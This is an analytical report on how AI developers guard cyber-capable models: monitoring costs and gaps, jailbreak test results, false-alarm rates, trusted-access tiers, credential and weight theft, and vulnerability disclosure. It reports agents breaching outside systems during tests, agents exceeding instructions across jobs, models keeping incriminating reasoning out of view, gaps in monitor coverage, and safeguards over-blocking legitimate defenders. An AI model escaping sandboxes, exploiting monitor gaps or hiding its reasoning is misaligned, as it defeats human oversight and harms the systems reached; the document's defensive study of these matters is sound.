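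The cost of monitoring depends on how often the monitor reads the transcript. Suppose a task has 200 steps, each step adds 5,000 tokens, and reading costs $1 per million tokens, the rough price from Hacktron's Chrome project. Reading everything once at the end takes 1 million tokens and costs $1, but by then any damage has happened. Rereading the full history after every step takes about 100 million tokens and costs about $100, because the monitor reads the early steps up to 200 times. Rereading it every 20 steps takes 5.5 million tokens and costs $5.50. Keeping notes instead of rereading can save money, but the notes may leave out details that later matter.

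OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind on Astra, mainly to catch actions the user did not authorise. It reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the monitor covers all tool use in Astra's public release and comes at "significant compute cost". The monitor works alongside the agent instead of approving each step in advance, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

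The longer system card describes some gaps in this coverage. Some requests through OpenAI's API carry no lasting identifier, so the monitor can't link them as one task or pause it automatically. Some customers also have agreements that OpenAI will not keep their data, which leaves much less to review when a pattern emerges weeks later. Anthropic generally requires checked users to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, though there are exceptions.

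Reading the model's reasoning may also become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In sabotage tests on a related model, GPT-6 Sol, monitors with access to the model's actions did much better than those with access only to its reasoning. A monitor designed for the test environment and given the full record almost always caught the model. Such a monitor may do worse in other environments, but the result is a good reason to record everything the agent does.

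Working for longer also gives an agent more chances to exceed its instructions. OpenAI tested this with dots, agents built on Astra that keep running and handle one job after another. When the number of jobs between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of tests with moderate violations rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. Typically, the agent carried information from one job into an unrelated one. None of the violations was severe. Testing only the shorter sequences would have missed this increase.

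### What Astra's refusal rate measures

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (95% confidence interval 88% to 94%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (54% to 64%), so chance doesn't explain the difference. The width of the intervals suggests that the test set had roughly 350 prompts, in which case Astra would have complied with about 30.

The 8.5% figure is not the share of attackers who would succeed. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so they are much harder to refuse than a typical harmful request. OpenAI also tested the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that a real attacker would face. And an attacker usually needs much more than one harmful answer to carry out a working attack.

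But the figure could understate an attacker's chances. The prompts were fixed, whereas an attacker can see a refusal and try something else. Ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of at least one success, and someone who finds a method that works can keep using it. OpenAI also ran a test with attackers that adapt over a conversation. The test counts the model as successful only if the model resists every attack within a given budget, which is closer to what a defender faces.

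The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the prompts were designed to beat models of its generation. Half of them came from an attacker model that OpenAI had also used to produce training data, and half from one it had kept out of training. The published figure combines both. If Astra refused every prompt from the attacker used in training, it must have refused 83% of those from the other. That would still be well above GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate, so Astra's training seems to have helped against new attacks too.

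The improvement did not extend to every kind of request. Astra's average safety score on difficult cybersecurity conversations from ordinary use was 0.970, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.983, but the average rose from 0.985 to 0.997 in the more realistic simulated tasks for agents. These changes are small, but they are a reason not to treat the jailbreak figure as a general measure of safety.

### What happened when people tested the safeguards

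ExploitGym tested the whole system instead of the model alone. After measuring GPT-5.5's ability with the filters off, Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on and repeated the tasks. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped the agent before it had used a single tool. The remaining attempts also failed, as the agent made an average of only 4.4 successful calls to the model and never got beyond studying the target.

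The safeguards achieved a perfect result, but the test was easy. The agent received the standard instructions, which asked for an exploit without disguising the request. The result shows that an honest or careless user would not get an exploit from GPT-5.5 this way, but not whether a determined attacker could.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works for many different requests without changes. It succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including those that required an agent to take several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

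The two tests may have used different versions of the filters, but their results are compatible even if the versions were identical. Safeguards can block every plain request and still fail against anyone who has spent a day finding a way around them. Such safeguards still reduce harm, because many would-be attackers lack the skill or patience to do that. They offer little protection against a spy agency, or against anyone once a working jailbreak becomes public.

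OpenAI has reported better results for Astra. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks before its release and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they were told more than ordinary users are about why a request was blocked. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and the company says it put measures in place against them. That search had the advantage of seeing the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard rules. The contrast suggests that whether testers find a jailbreak depends heavily on what they can see and how long they try.

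OpenAI also reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for weaknesses in GPT-5.6, and an estimated 200,000 for one measured part of the work on Astra. These numbers measure effort, and they would be more informative if OpenAI also reported how many serious jailbreaks it found per thousand GPU-hours and whether that rate was falling when the search ended.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose users give a model 1 million tasks in a day and 100 of them are malicious. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A classifier catches 90% of the malicious tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 malicious tasks and about 1,000 harmless ones, or 1,090 in total. The chance that a flagged task is malicious is

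$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%$$

To make half of the flags correct without catching fewer malicious tasks, the developer would have to cut wrongful flags from one in 1,000 harmless tasks to about one in 11,000.

Automatically blocking every flagged task would stop 90 malicious tasks and interrupt 1,000 legitimate ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a block disrupts the user's work. Losing one answer is annoying, but losing ten hours of an agent's work is much worse. Banning an account over a single flag would be indefensible, since 11 of every 12 bans would be mistakes.

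Having a person review every flag instead would take 545 hours a day at half an hour each, or about 68 full-time reviewers. They would spend most of their time on harmless tasks and might start to dismiss the alarms. A second, slower classifier can reduce the load. If it confirms 95% of the correct flags and only 2% of the false ones, about 86 malicious and 20 harmless tasks remain flagged. Around 81% of the flags are then correct, and seven reviewers can handle them, but the system now misses about 14 malicious tasks instead of 10. OpenAI uses the same approach, with a fast classifier followed by a slower one.

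The overall false alarm rate also doesn't show which users are affected. Defensive security work looks more like an attack than other work does, so most false flags will fall on defenders. If 5,000 of the million tasks are legitimate security work and they receive 800 of the 1,000 false flags, the classifier interrupts 16% of defenders' tasks, yet a company could truthfully advertise a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

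Waiting for repeated flags before acting against an account protects most users, who would almost never get two by chance, but it helps defenders much less. A defender whose tasks each have an independent 16% chance of a false flag has an 18% chance of at least two flags in five tasks. His account would start to resemble an attacker's because he does security work every day. This is one of the best arguments for checking such users in advance.

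A classifier that checks each step separately is more likely to wrongly flag a longer task. With a 0.1% error rate per step and independent errors, a harmless task of 200 steps has an 18% chance of at least one false flag. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its safeguards might stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A monitor that judges the task as a whole can avoid some of these errors, because a suspicious command may make sense given the steps before it.

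Safeguards have already wrongly blocked some work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how Anthropic's safeguards stopped his work in Claude Code. The message included instructions for applying for vetted access and a suggestion to try an older model. Anthropic approved him a few days after he applied. That is fairly quick for research, but it could use up much of the time a defender has before attackers exploit a new flaw. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users.

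Offering a weaker model is a sensible way to reduce the damage, and OpenAI does something similar. Its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, so it lets users in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked request on a less capable model. This is safe only if the weaker model would add little harm. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the newly blocked activity was harmful, so the tenfold increase could come from the classifier making more mistakes.

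### What to ask before trusting a safeguard

A judge should first check whether the test covered the system that customers use. A refusal rate for the model alone doesn't measure the system's other layers. AISI's trouble with GPT-5.5 shows that even a test of the whole system may not apply to the version being sold. The developer should identify the tested version, list the products and interfaces the test covers, and repeat the test after any major change.

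The test should also include skilled people who adapt to what they see, and it should record how long they need to get through. Knowing that experts got through after six hours is better evidence of how secure the system is than a refusal rate. If nobody got through, whoever judges the result needs to know how many people tried, for how long, and how much they could see.

Extra layers of defense add less protection when they miss the same attacks. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, 0.1% get past all three when their errors are unrelated, but 10% do when every layer misses the same ones. Developers should therefore report how often an attack that got past one layer also got past the next. A universal jailbreak is especially worrying because it suggests that the layers share a weakness.

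Testers should then measure what the attacker gained. A jailbreak may get a model to comply but impair it so much that it can't build anything that works. When OpenAI rates the severity of a cyber jailbreak, it uses ExploitBench to assess how much ability the jailbroken model has lost. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates severity from 0 to 4 based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For example, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects that flaw. A shared scale would help companies and governments discuss the failures they know about, but they couldn't use it to estimate how many they haven't found.

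Claims about monitoring long tasks need their own evidence. For a convincing test, the developer would run the monitor on complete malicious projects mixed with similar legitimate ones, and report how many of each it stopped and at what stage. The stage matters because stopping a project after the exploit works counts as detection but prevents very little. The developer should also publish how often the monitor wrongly blocks security professionals, since an average over all users hides that rate.

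The harm estimate depends on how much safeguards reduce the help attackers get, which none of the published figures directly measures. The earlier invented example assumed that safeguards deny this help to 80% of the attempts that would have used the model. Neither Astra's 91.5% nor GPT-5.5's perfect record in ExploitGym can replace that assumption. A better estimate would come from giving teams of different skill levels the same budget and the full production system, then counting how many build a working exploit they could not have built without the model.

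## Deciding who gets the full capability

Because safeguards also block legitimate security work, a developer has to decide whom to exempt, how to check them, and how much of the model's capability everyone else gets. The options range from keeping the model in-house to publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

| Choice | Who gets the dangerous skills | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
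|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | The developer's staff | Outsiders can't misuse it without stealing it | Defenders gain nothing while rivals catch up |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer invites | Makers of critical software can fix it first | The developer picks who gets protection |
| Checked users | Applicants who pass | Many more defenders get help | Impostors, insiders and stolen accounts |
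| General release with restrictions | Nobody, if the safeguards hold | Everyone gets the ordinary skills | A jailbreak can unlock the rest |
| Release of the weights | Everyone | Defenders need no permission and can keep their data private | Nobody can monitor its use or take it back |

A company can close an account or tighten a classifier within hours, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. This is a good reason to start with narrow access and widen it later. Even a general release can be undone if the developer keeps the weights. Claude Fable 5, for example, launched on 9 June 2026, and a jailbreak then led the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model and its less restricted version returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in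 over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence about how well the classifier would block new ones.

### From Glasswing to Fable and Mythos

Anthropic at first gave access to Claude Mythos Preview by invitation. On 7 April, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The idea was that fixing a flaw in a widely used program protects millions of people who never use the model.

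SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the new organizations on 2 June, including power, water and healthcare companies. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic still said at the time that it would not release models of this class to the public, because its safeguards weren't good enough. It released one a week later. Anthropic had named wide deployment as its eventual goal in April, so the change was less abrupt than it sounds, but a policy of withholding a model can evidently be short-lived.

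Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone, and when its safeguards block a cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Counting all blocked topics, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos has some of Fable's safeguards lifted and initially went only to Glasswing members.

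The pairing gives ordinary programmers most of the model's benefits. But anyone who gets past the classifiers is using the same weights as a Mythos customer, so the classifiers are very important. Anthropic kept the arrangement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop could mean that the classifiers block fewer legitimate requests or that they miss more harmful ones, and only jailbreak tests on both versions can show which.

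Restricting the strongest model also achieves little if the next one down is nearly as good. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. Some of those flaws may have been in the training data, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Still, a developer that restricted Mythos tightly and Opus lightly would leave much of the bug-finding ability available to anyone.

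### What applicants have to prove

On 6 October Anthropic began granting access to Mythos by application instead of invitation. Its Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, now has three tiers. All three include Mythos, and Glasswing's members are moving to the highest. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers and requires a further approval for its strongest cyber model.

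| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity or business check, no default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attack tests, exploit development | Proof of testing work, background checks, up to 75 users |
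| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals in defensive work, mostly on older or smaller models | Identity or business check |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and GPT-5.6 Cyber | Separate approval, single sign-on |
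| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | The strongest cyber model | Approval for this model, a list of permitted network addresses |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The Red Team tier requires much more. A company's internal testing team needs evidence of a security programme, such as an audit certificate, and must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can instead point to a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews within two weeks, but high demand has slowed them.

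These checks are much better at establishing who someone is than what they intend. One of the students in GTG-10007, the group with a private collection of exploits, had interned at a security company and might have had respectable credentials. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. But applicants only attest to many of the required security controls, so an outside assessor should ask which ones Anthropic verifies.

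Both companies try to limit how far an approval extends. Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's Codex app a user must also switch it on. Neither company lets customers resell access. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a security firm offers with the model, and clients of a managed service may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

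Users generally have to accept logging to get full access. By default, Anthropic's programme requires people to be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't support such review yet, so most customers who reach Claude through Bedrock can't join. OpenAI doesn't exempt Daybreak users from data retention by default. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, projects that have such an exemption generally need a separate safety-processing arrangement before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

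### How Daybreak's tiers differ in practice

The gap between the Blue and Red access tiers is larger than their names suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reported how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building an exploit chain. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removed the filters around the model but not the refusals it had learned in training. The test left out the everyday defensive work that Blue is for, so the low score doesn't mean Blue is useless. But a researcher who has to prove that a chain of flaws is dangerous needs Red.

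OpenAI has since restricted what Blue users can access. On 1 September it said that a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber skills first and that access through Blue would follow. By the end of November, Blue users had Astra's standard safeguards unless they were working within an organisation already approved for Red, in which case OpenAI offered them fewer refusals. To get fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, they needed Red itself. In August OpenAI had said that approved individuals could have either tier, but Red is now for organisations, with a few exceptions.

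OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to select Red customers on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95% of tasks in a test of remote exploits, while Astra with Blue refused all of them. GPT-6 Cyber failed one task, which implies that the test had about 20. That is too few to measure the success rate precisely, but enough to show the difference in refusals.

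Anthropic now lets individual researchers who pass the Defense check use Mythos 5.2, though not for exploit development. OpenAI reduces refusals for such researchers only on its less capable models. Anthropic's approach helps people who work alone on defense more, but it relies on classifiers to distinguish confirming a flaw from building an attack. If the classifiers fail, a user could build an attack with the strongest model.

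### Stolen and resold access

An attacker who can't pass the checks can steal the account of someone who has. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026 in which intruders broke into cloud accounts to use up the victims' AI quotas. In some cases fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in one day, and in the worst they reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. XBOW's Chrome exploit chain cost two-fifths of that $100,000, so one day of stolen usage could pay for similar work.

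Thieves also resell what they steal. GTIG found underground shops that offer leading models and jailbroken ones for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At the lowest price, the 2.3 billion tokens behind Hacktron's Chrome exploit would cost $230, a tenth of what Hacktron paid. At the highest price, they would cost $57,500. The range probably reflects large differences in quality, and a buyer may not get the model the seller advertises.

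Most stolen accounts carry ordinary safeguards, so they give a criminal cheap computing and someone else's name but not the full capability. Credentials from a trusted-access programme are worth much more, so deciding who gets access also means setting rules for passwords and keys. Anthropic describes an extortion group that used a stolen API key for about three weeks. Its programme currently requires Defense users to replace keys every seven days, which would have stopped the group sooner. But XBOW built its chain in six days, so a thief who took a fresh key could still finish something serious before the key expired.

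From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys in the Defense tier. Programs will instead have to prove their identity to get short-lived credentials. OpenAI requires hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts and, by default, accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. The list prevents a stranger from using an API key bought in an underground shop, though an intruder inside the customer's network could still get around it.

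Detection also has to be fast. One network of hijacked machines made millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours before the victim's credentials stopped working. A low spending cap would have reduced the loss even if no one had noticed the theft.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

Stolen weights are more dangerous than a stolen account because the thief can run the model without the developer's classifiers, retrain it to stop refusing, and keep it indefinitely. Withholding a model from the public doesn't remove this danger. If a developer can't protect the weights from a spy agency, it should count that agency among the model's users when estimating harm.

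For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encrypted the saved copies of the model, and monitored all internal use. The monitoring covers the model as well as the staff, which makes sense after the Hugging Face incident. These measures are sensible, but listing them doesn't show that an intruder would fail. Better evidence would be an exercise in which skilled outsiders, and an agent with the model's abilities, tried to steal a decoy file as large as the saved model.

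A large model's weights take longer to steal if the developer limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each. Copying the weights at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. If the machines can send out only one megabit per second in total, it takes about three months, which gives the security team a reasonable chance to notice. The limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so the developer needs physical controls too.

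Rivals can also copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic found one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. Distillation is slower and less complete than stealing the weights, but it requires only accounts with access to the model.

### When the weights are public

Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, open-weight models let a defender such as a hospital work on its own machines, without needing approval or sending anyone a description of its weaknesses. Attackers get the same privacy, as in the campaign that Unit 42 traced to an agent running mainly on a DeepSeek model.

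The developer's safeguards don't last long when users have the model's weights. A user can run the model without the separate classifiers and retrain it on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Researchers have tried to make models resist such retraining, with disappointing results. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that modest changes to the retraining procedure could defeat defences that had held up in their inventors' tests.

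Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has held up better, because a model can't easily recover knowledge it never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models without text related to biological weapons. The models withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, and filtering did not noticeably harm their unrelated abilities. But they could still use the dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

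That result probably transfers poorly to exploits. Knowledge about pathogens is fairly separate from other subjects, but building exploits requires the same understanding of memory, compilers and operating systems that a good programmer needs. If Anthropic is right that Mythos Preview's skill came from general improvements in coding, a filter would have to remove much of what makes the model useful. An agent working in the patch gap can also read the patch, and the filtered models remained vulnerable when they were given relevant information in this way. Filtering could still remove published exploits and techniques, which would make exploits harder for beginners to build.

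### What a lag of four to seven months is worth

If open-weight models can't be guarded, restricting the best closed models only delays wider access to the same capabilities. In July 2026, AISI put two leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that lag held, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview's April level at some point between August and November. The lead that Mythos 5.2 gave defenders in November would run out between March and June 2027. These dates are rough, since a lag measured on one set of tasks can differ from the lag in building exploit chains.

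Whether the time is enough depends on how long a repair takes from start to finish. Suppose defenders need 30 days to find and confirm a flaw, and the software's maker needs 60 more to produce a fix. Users then install it at the rate assumed earlier, with half the remaining machines updated every 10 days and a tenth never updated. If the lag is $L$ days and the defenders wait $a$ days for access, the share of machines still open when the open-weight model catches up is

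$$U = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{(L - a - 90)/10}$$

as long as $L$ is at least $a + 90$. Otherwise no fix exists yet and every machine is open. The waits in the table are those of the April partners, the organisations that joined in June, and an engineer with no route to Mythos before the programme opened up in October.

| Access | Still open after a 4-month lag | Still open after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
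| At launch, 7 April | 21% | 10% |
| After 56 days, 2 June | 100% | 11% |
| After 182 days, 6 October | 100% | 100% |

So the lag greatly helps defenders who get the model at once, but it may not help those who wait two months at all. Slow updating also uses up the advantage. If half of the remaining machines were updated only every 90 days, as might happen with equipment that a power company can't easily switch off, even the April partners would still have 81% of their machines open to attack after four months and 46% after seven.

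The defenders also have to find the flaws that attackers would later find with the open-weight model. If the April partners find 60% of these, they will have closed 47% of the openings after four months and 54% after seven. If they find 90%, they will have closed 71% after four months, so a more thorough search would help much more than three extra months. This supports giving partners enough computing power to search thoroughly, as well as early access.

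The calculation overstates the benefit of restriction, because attackers don't have to wait for the open-weight model to catch up. They can use weaker models to build exploits from the patches that early access produces. Early access therefore replaces a future danger from unknown flaws with an immediate one from known flaws. This is usually worthwhile, but only for organisations that install patches quickly.

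### Large firms and small defenders

The case for restriction rests on that head start. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical flaws by June. Critics can reply that finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until people repair them. CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations expect defenders to be overwhelmed in the near term, because attackers can exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. This objection is serious, but it counts even more strongly against releasing the full capability to everyone on the first day.

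The complaint about fairness is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which is easier for a bank than for a town council. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. In The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI concedes in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* that too many defenders still lack access.

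Small organisations still benefit when the large partners fix flaws in the browsers and operating systems they all use. But those fixes don't cover a clinic's custom booking system or a badly configured server, and nobody at Microsoft will look for flaws in those.

Money helps with part of the problem. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. But credits don't supply staff, and a council with no security engineer can't do much with a list of 300 possible flaws. It would probably benefit more from a service run by a vetted security firm than from its own account, if it can afford the firm's prices.

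Developers could reduce the unfairness without giving up the head start by announcing in advance when each group will get access. The June joiners and the October applicants could have planned around such a schedule, and the company would have to explain any delay. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. That body could also hear appeals. At present, applicants Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic.

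## Handling the flaws and exploits that tests and defenders produce

A successful exploit test leaves dangerous files behind. If an agent breaks into an up-to-date browser, the tester has a working zero-day exploit and a transcript that shows how to rebuild it. Defenders who scan their own software with AI accumulate similar files. Anyone who steals these files gets much of what the strongest model could provide and doesn't have to pass any access check.

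Even a test on known flaws can uncover new ones. Astra used two zero-days in its test on recent V8 flaws, and OpenAI said on 1 September that it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Before the first run, testers therefore need a plan for storing and reporting flaws, even if they don't expect to find any.

### Isolating the test

Isolation matters more in exploit tests than in most others. With the classifiers turned off, the sandbox may be the only barrier left, and the agent being tested is unusually good at escaping it.

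In 2026, agents from two developers reached real outside systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the Hugging Face attack, but tests with reduced safeguards lack that protection. It now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs code written by a model, and has designed its network controls so that one compromised part can't reach the internet by itself. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and begun using its own models to attack the test environment in simulation.

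OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of training and tests in which models use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, so the isolation has to be secure without relying on the monitoring.

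### Limiting who can read the output

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sends all reports about other companies' flaws through a mailing list that few employees can read. A manager keeps the records, and the disclosure team checks whether OpenAI itself uses the affected software. A working exploit needs tighter control than a report, with encrypted storage, a short list of named people who can open it, and a log of every access. The same controls should apply to the AI's transcripts, since anyone who reads one may be able to rebuild the exploit.

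Details of a flaw can also leak through the people who repair it. A message on an open-source security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) noted that maintainers now use AI services to write fixes and advisories. It warned that if a service's operator trains on those conversations, another user might later get the details out of the model, but it reported no case of this. Training a new model takes time, so the danger is greatest for flaws that stay secret for many months. Maintainers can avoid this risk by using a service that doesn't train on customers' data or by running a model on their own machines.

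Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check what a developer claims to have found. Carlini and colleagues therefore publish a hash of each report, a short string computed from its text. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but changing even one letter of the report would change the hash. Once Anthropic releases the report, readers can compute its hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since Anthropic published the original hash.

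Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these hashes, with 7,349 entries at the start of November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry shows only the hash and a date at first. Anthropic adds the severity once the maintainer has been told, and the project's name when the disclosure period ends. A hash can't prove that a flaw is real. The date beside it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published, so outsiders can rely only on the publication date.

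### Confirming that a flaw is real

A false report takes up time that a maintainer needs for real flaws. Anthropic therefore pays six security firms to reproduce its models' findings, judge how serious they are and write the reports. According to Anthropic (2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed.

That percentage includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker could normally reach the code. Maintainers can apply a stricter standard. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes five findings that Mythos Preview produced in curl. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, judged three to be false and one to be an ordinary bug, which left one vulnerability. Five findings are too few to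 overturn a rate based on thousands, but they show that the share confirmed can depend heavily on who checks them.

Severity ratings also drop when people review them. In April, Anthropic's contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62.4%. Garrity later found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude had put 91.5% in the top two classes and the maintainers had put 51.3% there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his comparison from the public ledger. Maintainers know best how people use their code, so I'd trust their ratings over the model's when deciding what to fix first.

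Exploits need checking too. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* reports that security workers had to check each of the hundreds of non-working exploits that followed October's PHP fixes. They couldn't ignore them, because a single working exploit would have made updating more urgent for everyone. If there were 300 and each took half an hour, the checking would have taken 150 hours of skilled work. Checkers can automate much of this by running each file against the old and repaired versions of the software on an isolated machine. The isolation also protects the checkers, since a file advertised as an exploit may contain hidden malware.

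### How many flaws have been fixed

When Anthropic announced thousands of zero-days in April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic published details of only some of the patched ones. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic counted another 5,500 from its open-source scanning up to October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had a high or critical rating. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

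Repairs are best documented for open-source software, because Anthropic publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026) passed on the first set to the same mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws found by Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
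| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of known fixes by about 3 a day. Anthropic removed many duplicates from its totals in November, so the number of reports sent was higher than the totals show.

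In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but software makers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported. An average over finished repairs leaves out the slow ones, which this early in the process makes patching look much faster than it is. The November total of 629 fixes is a better guide. Even if all of them were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, makers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months.

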